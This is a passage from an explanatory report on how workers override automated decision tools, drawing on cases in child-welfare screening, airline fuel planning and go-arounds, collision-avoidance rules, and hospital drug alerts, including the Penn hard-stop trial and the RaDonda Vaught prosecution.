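### Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

Staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, overrode their screening tool much more readily. When someone calls the county to report that a child may be at risk, a call screener recommends whether to investigate. Since 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from public records about the family. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to an exception.

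For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show screeners the wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the tool should have shown with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

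This is some of the best evidence that staff can catch a malfunction. But a score is "wrong" in the study if it differs from what a working tool would have shown, so the result doesn't show that screeners do better than a working tool. It is therefore compatible with the finding that most bail judges did worse than their algorithm.

Kawakami and colleagues later observed and interviewed the county's screeners and supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Staff said organisational pressures and incentives affected how they used the score, including pressure not to disagree with it too often, but they continued to override it.

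The screeners' reasons help explain the difference from the Polish job centres. Screeners heard the caller's allegation, which the score did not take into account, so they often had specific information to weigh against the score. They also knew that the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within about two years, while they were considering whether the child was safe now. Requiring a supervisor's approval made overriding more work, but it probably also reduced screeners' fear of taking the blame alone.

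Staff may also have had a goal other than accuracy. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found that following the score alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 percent.

The faulty scores came before the interviews, so screeners may not have been under the pressure they later described when they caught the fault. We also don't know how many more wrong scores they would have rejected without that pressure.

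### What would settle it

Workplace cases show how a penalty operates in practice, which experiments with small payments can't do. At naviHealth, a target could discourage overrides without any rule against them, through monthly figures, questions from managers and employees' fear of losing their jobs. But these cases can't show how staff would have decided without the penalty. For instance, the nursing-home patients might have left on the same dates because the physicians were cutting costs, even if coordinators had had no target.

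The cases that become public are also unusual. Reporters hear from employees who are angry or have lost their jobs, and rarely from those who thought a target was reasonable. An employer whose adherence target prevents many wrong overrides will probably never appear in the news.

An investigator could answer much of the question from the insurer's own records. For each patient, they would need the predicted stay, the coordinator's recommendation, the physician's decision, the date the patient left, and what happened next, such as a fall or a return to hospital. Independent clinicians who had not seen the software's predictions could then review a random sample of cases, including those in which the coordinator had followed the software.

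The investigator would have to link these cases to each coordinator's target, bonus, workload and disciplinary record. If coordinators began recommending fewer justified extensions when the target fell from 3 to 1 percent, while physicians' decisions on similar cases stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the target affected coordinators' recommendations. If coordinators mainly stopped recommending unjustified extensions, that would support the company's approach.

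Ross and Herman report that on 8 November 2023, naviHealth told staff who reviewed requests for nursing-home admission that they no longer had to keep to "very strict parameters". Until then, staff could not approve care for most people who already lived in nursing homes, and had to send those requests to a physician. The company could check the effect of relaxing the rules by comparing approvals and patients' later health before and after that date.

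The Minnesota court has ordered the company to produce some of the documents such an investigation would need. But they will not be publicly available, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, and they may be incomplete. UnitedHealth Group told the court that managers' notes are not part of personnel records, so those records may omit informal reprimands, such as a manager's spoken warning to a coordinator to approve fewer days.

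A trial would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. naviHealth could drop the target for a randomly chosen half of its teams and keep it for the rest. If 20 percent of patients returned to hospital under the target, the trial would need about 6,000 patients in each half to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 18 percent. It would need somewhat more if results were similar among patients with the same coordinator, as they tend to be. In 2023, naviHealth managed care for plans with more than 15 million members, so it could probably have found enough patients.

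## Aviation: legal authority, fuel disputes and abandoned landings

naviHealth could narrow its coordinators' discretion by changing a target, because the company had granted that discretion in the first place. An airline captain's discretion comes from the law. Aviation also has long experience of protecting staff who report mistakes, and most airlines keep recordings of how crews fly, whether or not anything goes wrong. This makes it a good place to see how much clear permission achieves by itself.

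### What the law protects

The American rule, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), makes the pilot in command, normally the captain, directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break any rule in Part 91, which contains the general rules of flight, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency." The captain must then send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

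A captain therefore needs nobody's approval before acting in an emergency, whereas a bank employee in the UAE must get approval to override a model. Any paperwork comes afterwards, and often there is none. But the FAA may later decide that there was no emergency, or that the captain went further than necessary. The rule also doesn't cover pay, promotion or training, so an airline can use these to penalise a captain without limiting her legal authority.

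A separate protection covers people who report mistakes. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme for pilots, controllers, dispatchers and others, and removes names before sharing their reports. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can still avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and revealed no lack of competence or qualifications. The pilot must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The FAA waives only the penalty and can still record the violation.

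This immunity covers only inadvertent violations, which excludes most overrides because they are deliberate. A captain who misreads her assigned altitude can claim it, but a captain who knowingly leaves that altitude because she distrusts the instruction has to rely on her emergency authority.

The European Union's just-culture law, Regulation 376/2014, also mainly protects reporting. It requires employers to adopt internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives.

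### Captains who asked for more fuel

American airliners must carry enough fuel to reach their destination, then an alternate airport where the rules require one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. Dispatchers and pilots use their judgement to decide how much more to carry, and the pilot has the final say, according to *Pilots*, an Associated Press report (Lowy, 2008). Dispatchers are airline employees on the ground who plan flights. They normally use software that calculates the fuel from the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds. A captain who added fuel in the 2008 disputes was therefore overriding a company plan that a computer had probably helped to produce, although press accounts of the disputes describe dispatchers and company norms and don't mention software.

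Fuel prices had soared, and a plane carrying extra fuel is heavier and burns more. Lowy reports that an Airbus A320 flying from Washington to Los Angeles burned about 4,300 gallons, costing $14,600, and that another 219 gallons would cost about $750. The $750 seems to be the purchase price, and most of the extra fuel would still be in the tanks on arrival. If carrying it burned 15 percent of it, the real cost would be about $110. The extra fuel would give the captain roughly 15 more minutes in the air.

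In July 2008, US Airways ordered eight captains who regularly carried extra fuel to attend training. In Fox News' *Pilots*, James Ray of the pilots' union said that the captains had requested "an extra 10 to 15 minutes worth of fuel" and that the sessions could put their licences at risk. The union bought a full-page newspaper advertisement accusing the airline of "a program of intimidation". A US Airways spokesman denied that the training was punitive. He said that the airline already required enough fuel for 60 to 90 minutes beyond the flight time, that the eight had routinely exceeded this, and that the company wanted to "figure out what they're seeing that we're not".

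The eight were among 4,500 pilots, according to ABC7 New York's *Pilots claim pressure to reduce fuel* (2008). An airline has good reason to question pilots whose habits differ so much from their colleagues', and it may find that they fly to airports with long delays. But this airline could have questioned the eight without ordering them into training, and equal review would require putting the same questions to the eight captains who carried the least fuel. By contrast, a pilot at another airline complained to NASA in March 2008 that his employer ranked captains by who landed with the least fuel. He had landed a regional jet with less than the FAA required.

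On 7 July American Airlines told its dispatchers that it would monitor their fuel records, and that those who ignored company guidelines could eventually lose their jobs. A captain can still ask for more fuel than the dispatcher has planned, but she has to argue with a colleague who may be risking his job by agreeing. Protecting only the person with the final say therefore leaves the people who advise her open to punishment.

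Continental Airlines warned its crews in a memo that "adding fuel indiscriminately" reduced profit sharing and possibly pension funding. The financial incentive was tiny, since $750 spread over a workforce of 40,000 comes to about two cents each. But the airline was also telling a captain's colleagues that her caution was costing them money. Bruce Meyer, a former Continental pilot, told ABC7 New York that he had used ruses in the paperwork to hide the fuel he added. Like the Polish job-centre staff who could change a profile by recording answers differently, he got the result he wanted without open disagreement, so his employer could learn nothing from his decisions to add fuel.

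It is unclear whether any of this made flying more dangerous. Calvin Scovel, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that reports of low fuel on the approach to Newark tripled between 2005 and 2007. More than half came from Continental flights, though Continental was the airport's dominant airline. Scovel's office reviewed 20 of the 151 flights that reported low fuel in 2007, and all of them had at least 45 minutes of fuel left. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if a dozen of the 151 had less than that, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in six.

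The FAA looked for breaches of the legal minimum and for cases in which an airline had refused a pilot's request, and found neither. This is good evidence that captains kept their formal authority, but it can't settle the union's complaint. A captain who fears being sent for training may stop asking, and nobody records the requests that pilots decide not to make. Both US Airways and American blamed the complaints on contract negotiations with the unions, and those negotiations did give the unions a reason to exaggerate.

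NASA's confidential reporting system worked as intended, and NASA sent the FAA a safety alert about the problem in September 2005, almost three years before the public argument. The FAA saw no violation of its rules, and a spokesman said it could not "dabble in the business policies" of an airline. The pressure remained even though the system protected the people who reported it.

### Why pilots rarely abandon a landing

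Much more evidence concerns the go-around, in which the crew abandons a landing, climbs away and usually tries again. The pilot who decides on a go-around overrides the crew's plan to land and does not have to disagree with a computer, so automation bias need not be involved.

Landing, like accepting an automated decision, is the easy option that everyone expects. Going around takes effort, burns fuel, delays passengers and is obvious to everyone on board. But most airlines require crews to go around if the approach is "unstable", for example because the aircraft is too fast, too high or not yet configured for landing at a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. A pilot who continues an unstable approach is therefore breaking a company rule, whereas a claims reviewer who accepts the software's decision is usually doing what her employer prefers.

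Pilots rarely follow the rule that they should abandon an unstable approach. About 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only around 3 percent of those, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, a million approaches would include about 40,000 unstable ones, and crews would abandon about 1,200 of them.

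The Foundation, a non-profit organisation, asked the Presage Group, a consultancy, to find out why. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports an online survey of 2,340 pilots from around the world. Presage asked each pilot to recall a recent unstable approach in detail, including what the crew discussed, how risky it felt and how the company responded. Some pilots had only gone around or only continued in the past five years. Those who had done both were randomly assigned to recall one or the other, which allowed a comparison between similar pilots. The table shows their answers.

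| Pilots who had done both | Recalling a go-around | Recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The approach felt risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Say the company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Say the company reprimands pilots for continuing | 50% | 45% |
| The company supported the decision afterwards (1 to 6) | 5.17 | 2.18 |
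| The company criticised the decision afterwards (1 to 6) | 1.48 | 2.22 |

Hardly any pilots expected a reprimand for abandoning a landing, and most were confident that their company would support them. They were much better protected than staff in most offices. They also reported little company pressure to land, rating it below 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Yet crews continued 97 percent of unstable approaches, so protection was not enough to get them to abandon these landings.

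It is harder to say whether consequences for continuing would have changed pilots' decisions. Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots who continued were less likely to expect a reprimand, but 45 percent of them believed that their company reprimanded pilots for continuing, against 50 percent of the other group, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Perhaps pilots knew the policy but had rarely seen it applied, since those who had landed mostly disagreed that the company had criticised them. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in an earlier account of the survey, *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, report that companies responded with neither clear criticism nor clear support. They believe this led pilots to treat unstable landings as normal.

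When managers seldom enforce a rule, A, the expected blame for carrying on in the formula for the override threshold, stays close to zero. In the claims office A is low because accepted errors stay hidden. Airlines have the data to find violations, since 91 percent of the managers in a companion survey said their company analysed data from its flights. But many airlines set their software to report an approach only when it broke more than one of the criteria, although their policies required a go-around for breaking one. Fewer than half of the managers said they knew their company's rate of compliance, and those who gave a figure estimated 34 percent on average. More than a third said they did not debrief every crew that broke the policy. In Premium on Safety (2020), Curtis says that pilots made their own decisions because they knew there was "little oversight from management."

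The largest differences in the pilots' survey were not about the employer. Pilots who landed had mostly seen little risk at the time, and many thought the company's criteria unrealistic. Protection from punishment gives a pilot no reason to go around if she doesn't think anything is wrong. Among all the pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled someone in the cockpit prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed.

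The survey has weaknesses. Presage randomly assigned which event a pilot recalled, but the events happened in different conditions, with go-arounds more often involving wind shear or poor visibility. A pilot who landed safely may also remember the approach as less worrying than it was. Under the random assignment, 36 percent of the whole sample recalled an unstable landing and 16 percent a go-around. That split would be almost impossible if each had been equally likely, so either Presage assigned more pilots to recall a landing or many of those assigned a go-around dropped out. The managers' survey had only 128 usable responses, probably from people more interested in the subject than most.

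### The pilots' side of the argument

Pilots have some reason to think the rule is too strict. Smith and colleagues asked 1,754 of the surveyed pilots when they personally would go around. More than 80 percent saw no need to do so yet if the aircraft was 10 knots too fast at 1,000 feet. Their limits for straying from the flight path were much closer to the official ones, and by 500 feet only about 10 percent would accept more than the rule allows. William Bozin of the Foundation told FlightGlobal that a small deviation from the criteria does not necessarily justify a go-around.

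Most pilots will also come to believe from experience that continuing is safe. *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from the airlines' trade association IATA, found that an unstable approach contributed to 26 percent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. Suppose there is one such accident in every million approaches, and 4 percent of approaches are unstable. Only about one unstable approach in 150,000 would lead to an accident. A pilot who landed 9,000 times in a career would have about 360 unstable approaches, and would almost certainly never have an accident from one. Yet on the same figures, an unstable approach would be about eight times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident.

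A go-around has its own dangers. Crews climb steeply close to the ground, sometimes through other traffic, and a typical short-haul pilot flies only one or two a year. Blajev and Curtis report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's speed limits or running short of fuel. Crews currently go around about 2.9 times in 1,000 approaches. If they also abandoned every unstable approach, that figure would rise to about 42. Potentially hazardous go-arounds would then rise from about 0.3 to 4 per 1,000 approaches, unless practice made crews better at them. In the presentation *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project* (Smith, 2018), Presage's chief executive said, "We don't want to have a go-around for every unstable approach."

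The Foundation's headline figure for the potential benefit is also uncertain. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents, multiplying the 65 percent that happen during approach and landing by the 83 percent that a go-around could have prevented. But their executive summary takes the 83 percent from a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and these make up about a third of accidents. If the figure applies only to excursions, going around could prevent about 27 percent of all accidents. Just over half of landing excursions followed a stable approach, so better compliance during the approach alone would not prevent them.

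Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend changing the rule as well as enforcing it. They say airlines should drop criteria that flag very low-risk approaches, and install systems that warn crews when an approach is unstable. Airlines should also have a no-fault go-around policy, set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Following up in this way is a middle course between punishing pilots for continuing and ignoring it. A pilot who expects a conversation after every unstable landing knows that continuing will bring a small but certain inconvenience, and the airline finds out why she continued.

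### Airlines that changed what crews do

Porter Airlines, a Canadian carrier, tried several of these ideas at once. In *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*, its director of flight operations, John Gronlund, explains that the monitoring pilot used to check silently at 500 feet whether the approach was stable. If it wasn't, the pilot could say only "go around". Under the new procedure, the monitoring pilot must say at 500 feet and again at 100 feet either that the aircraft is stable or what is wrong. Porter also adopted a no-fault go-around policy and monitored the results.

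Porter's go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. Gronlund says in a promotional leaflet, Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Workshop* (2018), that go-arounds from unstable approaches doubled while unnecessary ones fell. The new callouts may have mattered more than the no-fault policy, because a junior pilot will find it easier to say "ten knots fast" than to tell a captain to abandon the landing. Porter made the changes together and had no comparison group, so nobody can separate their effects. The rate was still low after the changes. If 4 percent of Porter's approaches were unstable, crews abandoned at most about one in 23 of them.

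Air Canada relaxed the rule instead. According to its presentation *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, the airline kept 500 feet as the height at which crews should aim to be stable but allowed them to keep correcting the approach down to 200 feet. It also rewrote its cockpit procedures to encourage compliance. The rate of unstable approaches that continued to landing fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36, a drop of 67 percent, though the airline reports 74 percent.

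Part of that fall may come from the new definition, since an approach that a crew corrects between 500 and 200 feet no longer breaks the limit. But measures that depend less on the definition also improved. The rate of being too high on the approach fell from 1.65 to 0.37, and the rate of landing too fast fell from 1.58 to 0.31. Air Canada introduced the changes as the pandemic began, when traffic and schedules were abnormal, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Still, crews seem to have flown better approaches under a rule that gave them more room for judgement.

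Compliance in the United States has barely changed. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022), by a group of regulators, airlines, unions and manufacturers, examined data from 2015 to 2018. Crews abandoned 3 percent of unstable approaches and 16 percent of the "egregious" ones. The group's later *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) puts the rates at less than 5 percent and 18 percent. Pilots abandon the most severe cases more often, but still continue more than four-fifths of them.

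The 2022 report also found large differences in compliance between airlines, which it could not explain. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis off the record that their crews complied almost 100 percent of the time. If those claims are true, pilots' compliance is not fixed at 3 percent. Comparing these airlines with the rest could show whether they follow up every unstable landing, punish crews for continuing, or have criteria that pilots respect.

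An airline might also make the go-around the default. According to FlightGlobal, military pilots in the 1970s, especially those flying from ships, treated every approach as a go-around unless everything looked right for landing, so continuing to land required a decision. An office could similarly leave a doubtful claim open until the reviewer found a reason to refuse it, instead of refusing it unless she objected. Nobody has shown that this habit would work for airlines, which make far more landings and have more reason to avoid unnecessary go-arounds.

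### When pilots must follow the machine

Pilots are instructed to follow a machine over a human controller in one situation, when their collision-avoidance system orders a climb or descent. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were heading towards each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on board the two aircraft ordered the Russian jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The cargo crew descended as ordered. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction, although the co-pilot pointed out that the system was ordering a climb. The two descending aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

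The controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision if the cargo plane had stayed level, and the system's orders would have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the system. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in much the same way. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow the system's order even if it conflicts with the controller's.

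American regulations also protect a pilot who overrides a human instruction in favour of an automated one. She normally needs permission to depart from a controller's clearance, but not in an emergency or when responding to an order from the collision-avoidance system.

Removing discretion makes sense here for reasons that seldom apply in an office. The two aircraft's systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so a crew that disobeys makes the other crew's correct response dangerous. The systems also measure the distance between the aircraft directly and more often than a controller's radar does, and the crew has only seconds to act. Following a needless order usually means little more than a brief change of height. A claims reviewer has more time, and wrongly overriding the software doesn't make her colleagues' decisions on other claims any less sound. A closer parallel would be two automated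 systems that depend on each other's next move, such as robots sharing a warehouse aisle.

Even in this case, the rule lets pilots disregard the order if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall or a collision with the ground. Pilots who use this exception must be responding to a specific danger, not a general feeling that the controller knows better.

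## Medicine: alerts, hard stops and the punished override

Doctors usually keep nearly all their discretion when they receive a drug warning, unlike pilots, who have almost none when they receive a collision-avoidance order. When a doctor orders a medicine by computer, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can dismiss most alerts and carry on. Hospitals have also tried blocking the order. In Tennessee, prosecutors charged a nurse after an override that ended in a patient's death.

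### How often clinicians dismiss alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46 to 96 percent. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent.

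| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction with another drug | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Risk to the kidneys | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Reviewers working on the same study usually agreed with each other, so the wide ranges probably come from differences in the alerts, the patients and the standards each team applied. A manager who knows only that her doctors override 90 percent of alerts can't tell whether they are careless or the alerts are poor. But in all five studies that looked for harm, Poly and colleagues list more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

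Researchers have mostly reviewed the alerts that doctors overrode rather than the ones they obeyed, as managers tend to do. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is an exception and sampled 200 alerts that doctors overrode and 182 that they obeyed. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Even if doctors obeyed all 28, they also obeyed 154 irrelevant ones. The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often.

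### Alert fatigue

Doctors who see too many unimportant warnings may stop reading them properly, a problem known as alert fatigue. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted the warnings at two Saudi hospitals. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines doctors ordered for inpatients. A doctor who ordered 30 medicines in a day would see about 97 alerts, and spending ten seconds on each would take about 16 minutes.

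Doctors overrode 95 percent of the 4.4 million alerts. Four-fifths of the alerts warned that the patient was already getting the same drug. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, could set off several of these warnings. Two clinical pharmacists judged 244 of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate.

Allergy alerts made up less than 1 percent of the total. Doctors overrode 91 percent of the main type, and the pharmacists thought the override was wrong in 14 of 37 sampled cases. These figures are consistent with the many duplicate warnings having taught doctors to click through everything, but they can't prove it because the hospitals had no comparison group with fewer alerts.

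*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, explains alert fatigue as a shift from deliberate thinking to quick habit. If so, alert fatigue is almost the reverse of automation bias and needs a different remedy. Promising not to punish overrides would do nothing for a doctor who already overrides nearly every alert, but removing useless alerts might help.

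*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating every override as a sign of fatigue, since the clinician may know of an exception or have seen the same message a minute earlier. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode only 37 percent of 2,361 genetic alerts warning that a patient's body breaks down certain painkillers slowly. They overrode 60 percent when the patient had used this kind of painkiller before, but about 4 percent otherwise. These clinicians seem to have read the alerts and weighed them against what they knew, although the figures don't show whether they were right.

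### What a written reason changes

Many hospitals ask doctors for a reason before letting them override an alert. The Saudi system required one, but its menu included "no overridden reason selected", and doctors chose that for 38 percent of overrides. Another 43 percent were labelled "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. Doctors typed their own text in 13,461 cases, and about two-thirds of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

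Clinicians may also give sensible reasons for an override that turn out to be untrue. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many false alarms, and doctors accepted 40 percent of the alerts. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. In 121 of those 338 cases the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, but only 43 of these patients were monitored.

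Across all types of promised action, clinicians followed through in 214 of the 338 cases, so only 43 percent of the sampled overrides were both appropriate and properly followed up. The sample covers the clinicians who overrode most often, and their colleagues may have done better.

In 80 cases clinicians chose "other" and left the explanation box empty, but Slight and colleagues found a possible reason for the override in the patient's notes in 70 of them. An employer that judged staff by the quality of their written reasons would have praised many clinicians who never did the monitoring and criticised many who had grounds for overriding but didn't type them.

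Requiring written reasons worked much better in a trial on antibiotics. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that clinicians in one group had to justify, in the patient's record, prescribing an antibiotic where guidelines advised against it. Over 18 months, their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23 to 5 percent. The control group's rate also fell, from 24 to 13 percent, so the requirement accounts for perhaps seven points of the 18-percentage-point drop.

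Two other groups did about as well on the raw figures. The rate fell from 20 to 4 percent among clinicians who were told how they compared with their peers, and from 22 to 6 percent among those whose software suggested other treatments. Although both falls were 16 points, only the peer comparison and the written justification had statistically significant effects. It is therefore uncertain whether asking for a written reason works better than suggesting another treatment.

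The antibiotic trial differed from the Saudi hospitals in two ways that probably matter. Clinicians were asked for a justification only when they were about to make one well-understood mistake, and colleagues might later read their answers. A doctor who has to justify dozens of trivial overrides a day will learn to type filler such as "CCCC". The trial measured unnecessary prescriptions, so it can't show whether the extra work deterred clinicians from prescribing antibiotics to patients who needed them.

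The reasons clinicians give for an override can also help the people who maintain the software. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians who overrode an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients left 98 comments. Some explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, which a hospital could use to correct the alert. Others left the decision to another doctor, and a hospital could use those comments to send the alert to someone else.

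### A stop that was hard to override

The University of Pennsylvania ran probably the clearest test of the harm that removing an override can do. Warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Brian Strom, who led the trial, considered this one of the very few drug interactions that researchers have shown to matter. Blocking orders should therefore have been more likely to help here than almost anywhere else.

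Strom and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, as usual. In the other group, anyone who did so saw an on-screen message that the computer could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get round this "nearly hard stop" by telephoning the pharmacist or by entering the one accepted reason, which was preventing a type of pneumonia.

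The trial began in August 2006. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

Nobody in either group faced discipline for ordering both drugs. The researchers changed only how much effort an override took (*c* in the blame formula), and the share of clinicians who insisted on their order fell by half.

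The university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after about six months. Four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Strom thought clinicians had probably been distracted partway through and never made the call. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients came to harm.

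If the hard-stop group had behaved like the control group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have succeeded, rather than the 111 that did. The stop therefore changed about 85 decisions and delayed four treatments. On those figures, it did more good than harm if a delay is less than about 21 times as bad as giving the two drugs together. In an editorial published with the trial, the physician David Bates argued that because the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections, patients who went without it faced a greater risk than the combination would have posed.

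The trial's measure of success also hid the problem. It counted any clinician who did not reorder within ten minutes as a success, whether they had given up the order for good reason or forgotten to telephone the pharmacist. A hospital that looked only at that number would have concluded that the stop was working very well. The researchers found the delays because the ethics board had insisted that they watch for harm to patients.

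Four delays are too few to rule out chance. Even if the control group had none, all four would fall in the hard-stop group by chance about one time in ten. But a blocked order followed by a forgotten telephone call is an obvious way for a delay to happen. The trial measured prescribing, so it doesn't show how many bleeds the hard stop prevented.

The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously help that denying it to the control group would be unethical. The hospitals later went back to the pharmacist's call, and about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes with good reason.

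Most alerts do less harm than this one, but they also change prescribing less. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It notes the Philadelphia trial as an exception because of the delays. Strom would still keep hard stops for orders with no legitimate exception, such as giving a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The Harvard hospitals in Slight and colleagues' study similarly blocked only life-threatening drug combinations and let doctors override alerts about the rest.

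### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to a computerised drug cabinet for Versed, a sedative, to help a 75-year-old woman with a brain bleed relax before a scan. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* uses court documents to describe what happened next. Vaught typed "VE", but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. When Versed didn't appear, she used an override that opened a larger selection, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles.

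Vaught did not check the label before injecting the drug, according to UNT Health Science Center. The patient had no pulse within the hour and died within twelve hours. Vaught reported her mistake immediately, and the hospital dismissed her eight days later.

Prosecutors had a serious case against Vaught, alleging ten separate errors. Relias Media's *Nurse’s Criminal Conviction Could Chill Safety Investigations* cites court records claiming that she must have looked directly at the words "Warning: Paralyzing agent". Advisory Board (2022) adds that she was accused of failing to read the drug's name and to stay with the patient to watch for a bad reaction. Each of these checks might have prevented the death, and none depended on the cabinet. Vaught told the state nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted".

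Her defenders pointed to failings at the hospital. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, notes in *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* that the cabinet showed only generic names and that the radiology department had no barcode scanner, which might have caught the mix-up. Hospital policy gave no guidance on how long to monitor a patient after a sedative like Versed. The World Socialist Web Site (2022), a political outlet that took Vaught's side, cited the safety researcher Bruce Lambert to argue that overrides were frequent at the hospital, even for Versed, and that staff often left sedated patients alone.

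If nurses overrode the cabinet routinely, the override alone is poor evidence that Vaught was reckless. She used it because she thought the machine was failing to supply the drug the doctor had prescribed, not because she disagreed with an automated decision. A rule protecting good-faith overrides could have covered her decision to open the larger menu and still left her answerable for not reading the label.

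The authorities disagreed about how bad Vaught's conduct was. Jordan Barab, a former American workplace-safety official, says the nursing board decided in October 2018 that she had not broken the profession's rules. The board later revoked her licence. In March 2022, a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced years in prison, but the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NurseJournal's *RaDonda Vaught Sentenced to 3 Years Supervised Probation*.

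A just-culture policy with an exception for gross negligence would not have easily settled the case, because the jury found gross neglect but rejected recklessness. An employee deciding whether to override can't know how a jury would classify that decision.

Some hospitals have since made the override safer without removing it. Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, now requires nurses to type five letters of a drug's name when they search during an override. This separates Versed from vecuronium, which both start with "VE". In an emergency, the extra typing adds about a second, far less than a call to the pharmacy would.

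### Did nurses stop reporting errors?

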